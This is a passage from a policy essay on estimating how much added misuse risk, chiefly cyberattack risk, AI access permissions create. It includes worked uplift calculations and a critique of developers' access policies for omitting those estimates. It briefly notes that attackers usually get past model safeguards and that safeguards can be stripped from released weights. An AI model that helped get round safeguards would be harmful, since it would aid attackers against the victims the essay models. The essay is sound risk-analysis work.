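In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with none. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' judgment that AI tools might hinder the attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which removed some of the high values that raise an average. No single factor drove the increases across all nine scenarios.

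For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts gave the estimates below. Each cell shows the most likely value, then the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
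| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.5m) |
| Total harm per year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The top of the range for total harm in the first column is about 200 times the bottom. The $1 million difference between the $103 million estimate and the $102 million baseline does not measure the harm AI added per year, because the baseline multiplies best guesses together, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The 6.4% in the baseline also leaves out the final stage, getting the victim to pay.

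The simulated experts' estimates were probably also too low. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

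#### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues also split uplift according to how AI helps. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI (actors times attempts) divided by the number without. In the invented example that opened this section, efficacy uplift is 6/5 = 1.2 and volume uplift is 36/20 = 1.8. Multiplying these by the 1.1-fold rise in harm per success gives 2.38, the ratio of the two totals.

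Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues looked for it by pairing scenarios that differed only in target size.

| Type | Result with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Rose in seven of nine scenarios, the exceptions being data theft with bought passwords and state espionage |
| Volume | Rose most for amateur email fraud and for data theft, fell for state espionage |
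| Target | No clear sign in ransomware, mixed signs in attacks on power companies |

Target uplift is especially hard to estimate if nobody of that kind has attacked such a target before. The baseline is then zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new number of attacks with no past attacks to base it on.

All nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues note that they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left it out because determined attackers usually could at the time. An estimate for a single affordance often needs this factor, because the affordance may do nothing except remove a safeguard.

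### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer is considering an affordance for 300 vetted researchers. Every input in this example is invented. In a given year, 1 in 10,000 holders is malicious, or loses control of the account to someone who is, and makes one attempt at a certain attack. The attempt succeeds 2% of the time with the affordance and 1.2% of the time with the best open alternative. The expected number of attempts is 300/10,000 = 0.03 a year, so the added risk is

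0.03 × (0.02 − 0.012) = 0.00024 successes a year,

or about one in 4,200 years. The table repeats the calculation for three other cases.

| Case (all inputs invented) | Expected attempts per year | Success with the affordance | Success without it | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers, against the best open alternative | 0.03 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.00024 |
| Vetted researchers, against a pre-AI baseline | 0.03 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.00054 |
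| General release | 1 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.008 |
| Leak from the vetted programme | 0.005 | 2% | 1.2% | 0.00004 |

The pre-AI baseline more than doubles the figure for the vetted researchers, but refusing access would prevent only 0.00024 of those 0.00054 successes.

General release adds about 33 times as much risk as the vetted programme. The affordance helps each attacker equally in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of attackers. In Anterola and colleagues' terms, the vetted programme has an exposure multiplier of 0.03.

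The leak case assumes a 0.5% chance each year that the affordance reaches one outside attacker, who makes one attempt. Adding this leak risk to the vetted programme's own risk gives 0.00028 successes a year. This total assumes the leak ends within a year. If the developer could not revoke what had leaked and one new attacker used it every year for ten years, a year's leak risk would be 0.0004 successes, more than the risk from the researchers. That figure would be lower if open models caught up in the meantime.

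The 1.2% also assumes that the researchers' existing access is no more useful to an attacker than the open model. Suppose the affordance removes a safeguard that an attacker could have got past 40% of the time anyway, using the open model otherwise. The chance of success without the affordance is then

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1.2% = 1.52%,

and the added risk from the researchers falls from 0.00024 to about 0.00014.

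These are numbers of successes, and the expected harm also depends on how much harm each success does. If each success costs $50 million, 0.00028 successes a year means an expected loss of $14,000 a year, which many research programmes could justify. If each success kills a million people, the same rate means 280 expected deaths a year, which very few programmes could justify.

### Replacing the points with ranges

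None of these inputs is known to two significant figures. The table below gives a range, also invented, for each uncertain input and shows how the total of 0.00028 changes when only that input varies.

| Input | Range | Total added successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Holders who are malicious or compromised | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.00006 to 0.0024 |
| Uplift per attempt | 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points | 0.00007 to 0.0011 |
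| Yearly chance of a leak | 0.05% to 5% | 0.00024 to 0.00064 |

The share of access holders who are malicious or compromised affects the estimate most. The leak probability is just as uncertain, with a hundredfold range, but it changes the estimate less because it affects a smaller part of the total.

Next, all the inputs should vary together. Setting both inputs for the researchers' own risk to their lowest values gives 0.000006, and setting both to their highest gives 0.0096. Those extremes are too far apart to be a fair summary, because two independent inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges together. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this. With certain simple distributions, a formula gives the same answer. Treat each range as a 90% interval and each input as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The malicious share could then be off by a factor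 of 10 in either direction, or 1 power of ten, and the uplift by a factor of 4, or 0.6 powers of ten. Together they could be off by

√(1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.17 powers of ten,

a factor of about 15. The 90% interval for the researchers' own risk therefore runs from about 0.000016 to 0.0035, and the malicious share accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance on this scale.

The median is still 0.00024, but a few very high values raise the mean to about 0.0009, almost four times the median. Expected harm depends on the mean, so a developer that multiplied its best guesses would underestimate expected harm even if every guess was a fair median.

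### When to stop estimating

A developer needs only enough precision to make the decision. Suppose the vetted programme's research is worth $1 million a year and each successful attack costs $50 million. The programme breaks even at 0.02 added successes a year. With every input at the top of its range, including the leak probability, the estimate is 0.0112 added successes a year, an expected cost of $560,000. Because this upper bound is below the break-even point, the developer can approve the programme without settling whether the true figure is 0.0001 or 0.001.

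The developer may be able to bound uplift with even less work. Uplift can't exceed the absolute risk with the affordance, since the risk without it is never below zero. In the example, the absolute risk from the researchers is 0.03 × 2% = 0.0006 successes a year, or $30,000. If the developer trusts those two inputs, it can skip testing open models.

A further test is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Suppose general release would also bring $1 million a year in benefits, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the uplift is 0.2 points and a 20% chance that it is 3.2 points. The average is 0.8 points, as before. With one expected attempt a year, the expected losses are as follows.

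| True uplift | Probability | Expected loss per year | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 80% | $100,000 | Release |
| 3.2 points | 20% | $1.6 million | Refuse |

Without a test, the developer should release, since the average loss is $400,000. A perfect test would save it $600,000 in the 20% of cases where release is a mistake, so for a year's release the test is worth

0.2 × $600,000 = $120,000.

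Real tests are worth less because their results are sometimes wrong. For the vetted programme, the same test would be worth nothing, because the developer should approve the programme whether the uplift is 0.2 or 3.2 points.

A budget of $120,000 is too small for most human trials, since distinguishing a 4.4% success rate from 1.2% would again take more than 400 people per group. It might cover automated tests of the model.

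The sensitivity analysis should determine which test to run. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests working on the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper limit of the risk, or on the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. For the vetted programme, that would mean checking how well the vetting works before testing the model further.

### Asking experts about the parts or the whole

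These methods have drawn some of their sharpest criticism for relying on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in any of their risk factors. Some of their results also suggest that the experts found the task difficult. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was three times lower than the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average did not reliably report wider ranges.

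Krys, a co-author of the cyber paper, discussed the problem with a commenter called Fabien under a LessWrong post about the project. Fabien suggested describing a new model's abilities to experts and asking them directly for the median annual risk. He expected this to be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates, particularly when experts know more about a model than its benchmark scores.

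Krys replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. He cited a textbook and three older studies in favour of splitting questions up, but conceded that recombining the answers might undo the gain. He also agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said that some experts considered the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the stage they were estimating.

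Fabien disputed that easier agreement was an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on the narrow facts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the facts fit together, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts who are asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, so their answers could differ for reasons unrelated to the risk. He had wanted to use both methods and check one against the other, but the team lacked the time and money.

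Asking experts about the parts also makes it easier to estimate the effect of one affordance. The affordance may change the total risk by a few percent, while an expert's estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the expert estimated the total twice, with and without the affordance, the difference would mostly reflect the expert's inconsistency. But the expert has some chance of estimating how the affordance changes one stage. Fabien's objection still applies to the finished estimate, so the developer should show the experts that estimate and ask whether they believe it. If they think it is ten times too low, the risk model has probably left something out.

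GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* combines the two approaches. It breaks risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and it also draws on a 2025 pilot survey that asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to estimate the overall risk. When they assumed that widely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey preceded the release of Claude Mythos, so it is better evidence about the method than about current risk.

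### Reactions, dependence and false precision

Fabien's other main criticism was that the models ignore how attackers and defenders react. If an attack becomes more profitable, more people attempt it, and more often. If losses mount, victims spend more on defence. Krys agreed that this was probably the models' biggest drawback, but doubted that asking for totals would handle it better. Murray and colleagues hold defences fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

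The effect on the worked estimate could be large. The affordance raises the chance of success from 1.2% to 2%, a factor of 1.67. If the number of attempts rose by the same factor, expected attempts would go from 0.03 to 0.05 a year and the added risk would be

0.05 × 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.012 = 0.00064,

almost three times the original 0.00024. If defenders instead halved the chance of success both with and without the affordance, the added risk would fall to 0.00012. An analyst who can't predict these reactions can at least calculate both cases.

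Dependence between inputs can cause a similar error even when no one reacts. Suppose the affordance adds 0.1 points to a novice's chance of success and 1.5 points to an expert's. If half the malicious holders are novices and half are experts, the average uplift is 0.8 points. But experts are better at passing the vetting. If they make up 90% of the malicious holders, the average uplift is 1.36 points and the added risk rises to about 0.0004. Estimating each class of attacker separately avoids this error.

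Uncertainties can be linked too. If the developer is too optimistic about people in general, it may underestimate both how many holders are malicious and how skilled they are. If the two inputs are perfectly linked, the 90% interval in the example widens to the full range from 0.000006 to 0.0096. Statistical methods can represent weaker links, but Krys pointed out that they need more parameters, which experts would also have to guess.

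It is also unclear which methods count as good practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art. The nuclear and aerospace industries have long calculated the probability of disasters, but their methods depend on engineers being able to list the main ways a system might fail, and general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to make such a list. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold, and used their model to identify what evidence was missing.

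Rare disasters are another source of false precision. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $10 million and 1% cost $4 billion. The average is about $50 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $10 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these disasters separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount rather than the expected loss.

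Murray and colleagues defend publishing numbers despite all this because numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For that purpose, the inputs and ranges matter more than the final figure. "Between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 300 a year" is a more honest summary of the researchers' own risk than 0.00024, and even that range could be too narrow. In the earlier example of a programme that attracted a worse mix of applicants, 1 holder in 220 was malicious. Using that rate here would give 1.4 malicious holders a year and an added risk of 0.011, which is more than the estimate for general release. At least one of the inputs would then have to be wrong, because anyone who got through the vetting could also use a public service.

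## Why access policies omit the estimate and how they could publish it

An estimate such as "between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 300 a year" would fit on one line of an access policy. Three documents from the second half of 2026 address who should get what access, but none gives such an estimate for any single permission. They are version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in July; Toh and Jain's proposal for tiered access; and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese AI company Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

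Three documents can't show how common the omission is. The sample leaves out the European Union's code of practice and the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for researchers and cyber defenders. Any of these might contain or require figures.

### What the documents specify

| Document | Affordance | Baseline | Threat actor | Estimate for one affordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Exemptions from classifiers for trusted users | None for the exemptions | Given for the weapons thresholds, not for the exemptions | None |
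| Toh and Jain | Downloading, fine-tuning and redistribution, by tier | None | None | None |
| Open-weight framework | Release of the weights, in full or in stages | Existing tools and closed models, with no date | Four types | None |

Anthropic lists the exemptions among its safeguards for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The attackers it considers have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic does not estimate how much more such a person could do with an exemption than without one.

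Anthropic comes closer in its recommendation for the whole industry. It wants developers to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using a product or stealing its weights. That argument needs a baseline likelihood and a threshold for a significant increase. Anthropic gives neither, so "significantly" could mean a tenth of a percentage point or ten points.

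In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to vet partners who needed weaker safeguards by judging their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Trustworthiness affects the chance that someone with access is malicious, and benefits are weighed against the risk. Neither criterion measures how much the access would help a malicious user. Two equally trustworthy laboratories with equally useful projects could get the same answer, even if one wanted a single filter turned off and the other wanted a helpful-only model.

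Anthropic publishes numbers about absolute risk, such as its ranges for novel biological weapons. Its policy requires each Risk Report to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards, but it doesn't require Anthropic to work out how much of that risk comes from each permission.

Toh and Jain have a formula for how widely a regulator should allow access to an AI system:

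*B* = max{*X* : *R*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *K*) ≤ *R*max}.

*X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads. *R* is the expected harm, which depends on the system's capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the stakes in the field where people use it (*D*) and the strength of the remaining controls (*K*), which broader access weakens. *B* is the broadest access that keeps expected harm within the regulator's tolerance, *R*max.

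A regulator would need values for *R* to use this formula, but Toh and Jain offer only illustrative curves. They also don't subtract a baseline from *R*. Suppose a regulator tolerates one successful attack a year, and broad access to a system would lead to 1.2 successful attacks a year. If 1.1 of those would happen anyway with an open-weight model, a regulator following the formula would still restrict access, although this could prevent at most 0.1 attacks a year. A regulator worried about total risk might want that result, but it should know how small the benefit would be.

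The open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has the most complete set of inputs for an estimate. It recommends comparing a release with existing tools and closed models, and it divides users into four types. Ordinary users rely on other people's bypass tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a model, and well-resourced actors have about as much money and expertise as the developer. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. But the framework covers the release of weights, which grants several permissions at once, and it sets thresholds by "holistic judgment" instead of a number.

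### Reasons the documents give

The most direct explanation for the omission is that the methods aren't ready. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for strong arguments and concedes that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Toh and Jain also call the science of evaluation young.

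Concordia AI and Z.ai report that most current evaluations fail to measure models systematically against baselines, so for many permissions there may be no result to publish. But a developer that hosts a model can run the same automated tests with one permission switched on and then off. OpenAI published a similar comparison for an open-weight model when it tested gpt-oss before and after malicious fine-tuning. Human trials are much harder to run, but a developer without one can publish an estimate with a wider range. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a wider range for the risk that remains after safeguards in open-weight models, where they think the uncertainty is greater than for hosted ones.

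Another documented concern is that publishing the estimate could help attackers. Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact information from a Risk Report if someone could use that information to cause harm. A list of permissions ranked by uplift would show thieves which accounts are most worth stealing, though most thieves could guess that access without filters is worth more than access to log-probabilities. A developer can publish the uplift and leave out more sensitive details, such as how often monitoring catches misuse, which vetting checks are weak and which harmful tasks the model does well.

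The policy also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic has used this power extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help its rivals move faster. That worry is plausible for evidence of faster research but less so for the effect of a filter exemption, because a rival would learn little about training a better model from reading that an exemption adds four percentage points to an attacker's chance of success.

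A company may remove an estimate from a published document for safety or to protect trade secrets, but neither reason explains why its policy doesn't require an estimate in the first place. Anthropic has promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, so if it had removed an uplift estimate, readers should be able to see that something was removed.

### Reasons that remain guesses

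None of the three documents gives the following reasons for leaving out uplift estimates, although each could plausibly influence a developer.

Lawyers may fear that publishing the estimate would create liability. If a company publishes an expected 0.006 additional attacks a year and an attack then happens, victims could cite the figure as proof that the company knew the risk. But a company that removed safeguards without estimating the risk might look more careless. Anthropic already publishes ranges for far deadlier events, so fear of liability has not stopped it from publishing some estimates of this kind.

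Estimates also go out of date. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months at hacking, so a baseline could be obsolete before the developer next revises its policy. Anthropic has a suitable schedule for updates, since it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But testing too often can make the results less reliable. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because rushed tests can fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

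A developer needs estimates only for the bundles of permissions that people can actually get, even though eight permissions can form 256 bundles. If it has five groups of users, and each group has all the previous group's permissions plus one more, four estimates cover the whole scheme, one for each step. Someone who joins two programmes could have a bundle that neither programme's estimate describes, so the developer should either add an entry for that combination or prohibit it.

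A simpler explanation is that no one has required developers to include the estimate. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and the marginal risk analysis that the policy sometimes requires compares whole models, not single permissions. The company could follow every rule in the policy without estimating the effect of any single exemption. But Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, and it could do the same with this estimate. A short amendment could add "uplift from each exemption" to the required contents of a Risk Report.

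Qualitative terms may also be easier to defend, since it is hard to prove that someone was not a "trusted user," while a forecast of 0.006 attacks a year can turn out badly wrong. Anthropic's history shows how precise commitments expose failures. An early version of its policy required a sixfold safety margin, which it called a scaling buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

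An uplift estimate is a forecast, so a developer can revise it when new evidence arrives without breaking a promise. That makes it different from a commitment that nobody can measure, which may be reasonable to drop. GovAI made a related point about the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saying that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

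### An entry for one permission

A policy could have one entry for each permission it offers. The example below is for the researcher who wants to fine-tune a hosted model. All the figures are invented, including the test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Field | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Fine-tuning a hosted model on the holder's own data |
| Holders | 300 vetted researchers |
| Existing bundle | Querying, with trained refusals and classifiers on |
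| Baseline | Kimi K3.1 Pro, refusals removed, ten working days of elicitation, tested December 2026 |
| Threat actor | One to three years' security experience, $50,000 and a month to spend; enters by a false application or a stolen account |
| Attack | Breaking into a small company's network |
| Success per attempt | 8% without the permission, 12% with it |
| Uplift per attempt | 4 percentage points (90% interval 1 to 8) |
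| Cost per success | $12,500 without, $7,500 with |
| Attempts by misusers | 0.15 a year (range 0.015 to 1.5) |
| Added successes | 0.006 a year (range 0.00015 to 0.12) |
| Main uncertainty | How many holders are malicious or lose control of their accounts |
| Safeguards assumed | Classifiers screen the altered model's replies; staff act on alerts within a day |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

Both success rates are for attackers who can also use the open-weight model, so the difference between them is the marginal uplift. Multiplying 0.15 attempts by 4 percentage points gives 0.006 added successes. The ends of the range are the product of the two lowest inputs and the product of the two highest. This makes the range wider than a 90% interval, which is appropriate because readers will use it as a bound.

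Readers can use these figures to check the decision. If an average break-in costs the victim $2 million, the expected loss is $12,000 a year, or $240,000 at the top of the range. A programme whose research is worth $1 million a year would be worthwhile even at the top of the range. If the research were worth $100,000 a year, the developer would have to narrow the range or explain why it was willing to accept the risk.

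The entry describes a single attack. A developer would need separate figures for an attack in another field, such as biology, with different threat actors and possibly a different open model as the baseline. The developer could state the rest of the entry once for both attacks.

#### When the entry expires

An old estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a better open-weight model appears in February and raises success without fine-tuning to 11%, while success with fine-tuning stays at 12%. The true uplift is then 1 point, so the published estimate of 4 points is too high. If the developer instead upgrades the hosted model, success with fine-tuning might rise to 20% while success without it stays at 8%. The uplift would then be 12 points, and the published estimate would be dangerously low.

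A developer can therefore leave its baseline out of date for a few months more safely than it can keep using an estimate made before its own model changed. The exception is when a new open model complements the hosted one, which could increase the uplift.

The entry should also list events that require a new estimate before the expiry date. Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that developers of open-weight models retest the affected components after a material change in the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or form of release. The same list would work for a hosted model. For a permission, the developer could add:

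- a second permission for the same holders;
- a large increase in the number of holders;
- an open-weight model that does much better than the baseline on the same tests;
- a confirmed case of misuse or theft;
- the discovery that an assumed safeguard was not running, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

An expiry date does little unless the policy attaches a consequence to it. The policy could bar the developer from admitting new holders until a new estimate is finished, while existing holders keep their access. After an event that probably raised the risk, such as the failure of a classifier, the policy could suspend everyone's access. Researchers would need to know these rules when they apply for access, because a suspension could ruin a study already under way.

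Staged releases need a new entry at each stage. Concordia AI and Z.ai describe how Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and added an API, and published the weights last. A developer could revise the entry at either earlier stage and withdraw access if the new figure was too high, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are public. The entry for the last stage should therefore cover the whole period in which attackers might use the model, and should not include any protection from monitoring or hosted classifiers.

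### A public range and a confidential annex

The published figures need supporting evidence, some of which the developer should keep private. A confidential annex could hold the test tasks, the elicitation methods, the results for each stage of an attack, the share of malicious applicants who pass vetting, and the rate at which monitoring catches misuse.

The public entry can protect some of these details by combining them. In the example, 0.15 attempts a year could mean 0.03 malicious holders making five attempts each, which would suggest that monitoring catches an attacker on about one attempt in five. It could also mean 0.15 malicious holders making one attempt each, which would suggest that monitoring catches nearly every attempt. Readers can still calculate the risk, but an attacker can't tell from the entry which is right.

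Rounding or widening the published range can hide more about the tests. If the private range for uplift is 3 to 5 points, publishing 1 to 8 reveals less without understating the risk. A range of 0 to 50 would also be accurate, but most readers couldn't use it to judge the decision.

#### What the reviewer would check

Anthropic's policy already has rules for this kind of arrangement. Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report and briefly explains each redaction where possible. An outside reviewer gets a private version, from which Anthropic may remove only what the law prohibits it from sharing or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report, so some of them could notice if the public version was misleading.

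The reviewer must know how evaluations can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company chooses the reviewer with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's reasoning, whether the redactions are justified, and whether any redacted material bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the company.

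Under these rules, a reviewer of an uplift estimate could check whether the published range contains the whole private range and whether someone who had read the annex would make a different decision about access. The public can't answer either question, but the reviewer could answer both without disclosing any of the tests.

But Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times, but an exemption for a less capable model might never get one. A policy that relied on confidential annexes would need to require review in more cases, such as whenever readers could not check a decision from the public figures alone.

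#### What METR's reviews suggest

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how the terms of a review affect its value. The reviews cover misaligned AI and automated research, so they are evidence about the review process, not about misuse estimates. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

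They stated these terms at the start of the review, which helps readers decide how much weight to give it. A reviewer who sees only the written report can find a bad argument or a missing baseline. But the reviewer may never find out that the testers put less effort into the open model than the hosted one, unless the report mentions it. Checking an uplift estimate properly would require access to the test logs.

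METR had much more access for its work on automated research, which it published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The reviewers therefore had more evidence to work with, but readers still couldn't check much of it themselves.

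Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

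The August report also shows how a public bound can sound firmer than the private estimate behind it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by a factor below 2. Its private central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

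The same thing could happen with a permission. Suppose the private estimate of uplift is 4.9 points, with a range of 2 to 9, and the developer publishes "below 5 points." The central estimate supports this statement, but nearly half the probability might lie above 5. Requiring the public range to be at least as wide as the private one would prevent this mismatch.

### The case against publishing numbers

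Some objections to publishing the estimate are strong, even if the estimate is worth making. People tend to remember a central figure and forget its range, so "0.006 attacks a year" could spread without the 0.12 at the top of the range. A journalist or regulator might also compare the 0.006 with another company's 0.003, even though the two companies based their estimates on different tasks, attackers and open models.

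Publication also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate. The developer chooses the threat actor, the tasks and the elicitation effort, and each choice can change the result without anyone lying. For instance, a developer could test only expert hackers, who may gain least from the permission. A fixed threshold would make this worse, because the developer could adjust the test until the result fell below it.

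Staff may avoid writing down an alarming possibility if they know their estimate will appear in public, and perhaps in court, so a developer might be more honest in an internal document. An internal estimate can still improve the decision about access, which is its main purpose.

But if the estimate stays private, outsiders can't detect a weak baseline or a badly chosen attacker. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI. She says companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field needs much more concrete evidence before it can agree on standards.

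Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the estimate. Companies would learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid AI development, could take part. The public could also see how evaluators reached their conclusions and judge them, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a friendly evaluator.

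All three benefits would apply to misuse estimates too, but evidence about misuse can itself help someone cause harm. A detailed record of where a model succeeded in planning an attack is more dangerous to publish than a record of how a company monitors its own AI agents, though the second could also help a hostile insider. For misuse, it makes sense to publish a test's design and overall results while keeping the tasks and transcripts in the annex. According to Cotra, METR similarly published a methodology appendix for one of its investigations but not the prompts or code.

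The objection about gaming is harder to answer. Outside reviewers would help, especially if they chose the threat actors and tasks themselves. Asking each developer to report the attacker band with the highest uplift, along with any others it chooses, would also help.

### Starting with bounds or rankings

A developer that isn't ready to publish a full range could start with an upper bound. Uplift can't exceed the attacker's chance of success with the permission, so one group of tests can be enough. Suppose testers who have both the fine-tuned model and the best open alternative fail at all 100 of a set of independent tasks that represent the attack. With 95% confidence, the true success rate on such tasks is below

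1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

The developer could then publish "below 3 percentage points per attempt" without running a group that lacks the permission.

Such a bound also stays valid longer than an estimate that subtracts a baseline, because a modest improvement in open models affects it less. It needs retesting if the hosted model changes, if attackers find better ways to use that model, or if a new open model is good enough to raise the success rate of the combination above 3%. The true uplift could still be more than 3 points if the test tasks are harder than the real attack or the testers used the model badly.

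For a capable model, the bound may be too high to be useful. If the testers succeed at 60 of the 100 tasks, the bound is at least 60 points, although the uplift might be close to zero because the open model alone does equally well. The developer then has to test the other group too and compare the results. Starting with bounds shows which permissions need that extra work.

Ranking permissions requires even less. Experts whose risk estimates for a helpful-only model differ tenfold may still agree that it would help an attacker more than log-probabilities would. Concordia AI and Z.ai use a simple ranking for open-weight releases, recommending the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the closed frontier, standard protocols for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. A developer could similarly rank permissions and test the highest-ranked first.

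The ranking of forms of access can change with the threat. Log-probabilities would rank near the bottom for network break-ins but much higher for stealing details of a model. The ranking can also change with the access people already have. Fine-tuning might rank high for ordinary users and low for people who already have a helpful-only model. A published ranking should therefore specify the attack and the existing access, just as a numerical entry would.

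A ranking also can't show whether any of the permissions is safe enough to grant. All eight could add very little risk, or even the lowest-ranked one could add too much. A developer might publish a ranking when it launches an access programme, add upper bounds by the first review, and work out full ranges only for the permissions whose bounds are too high to settle the decision.
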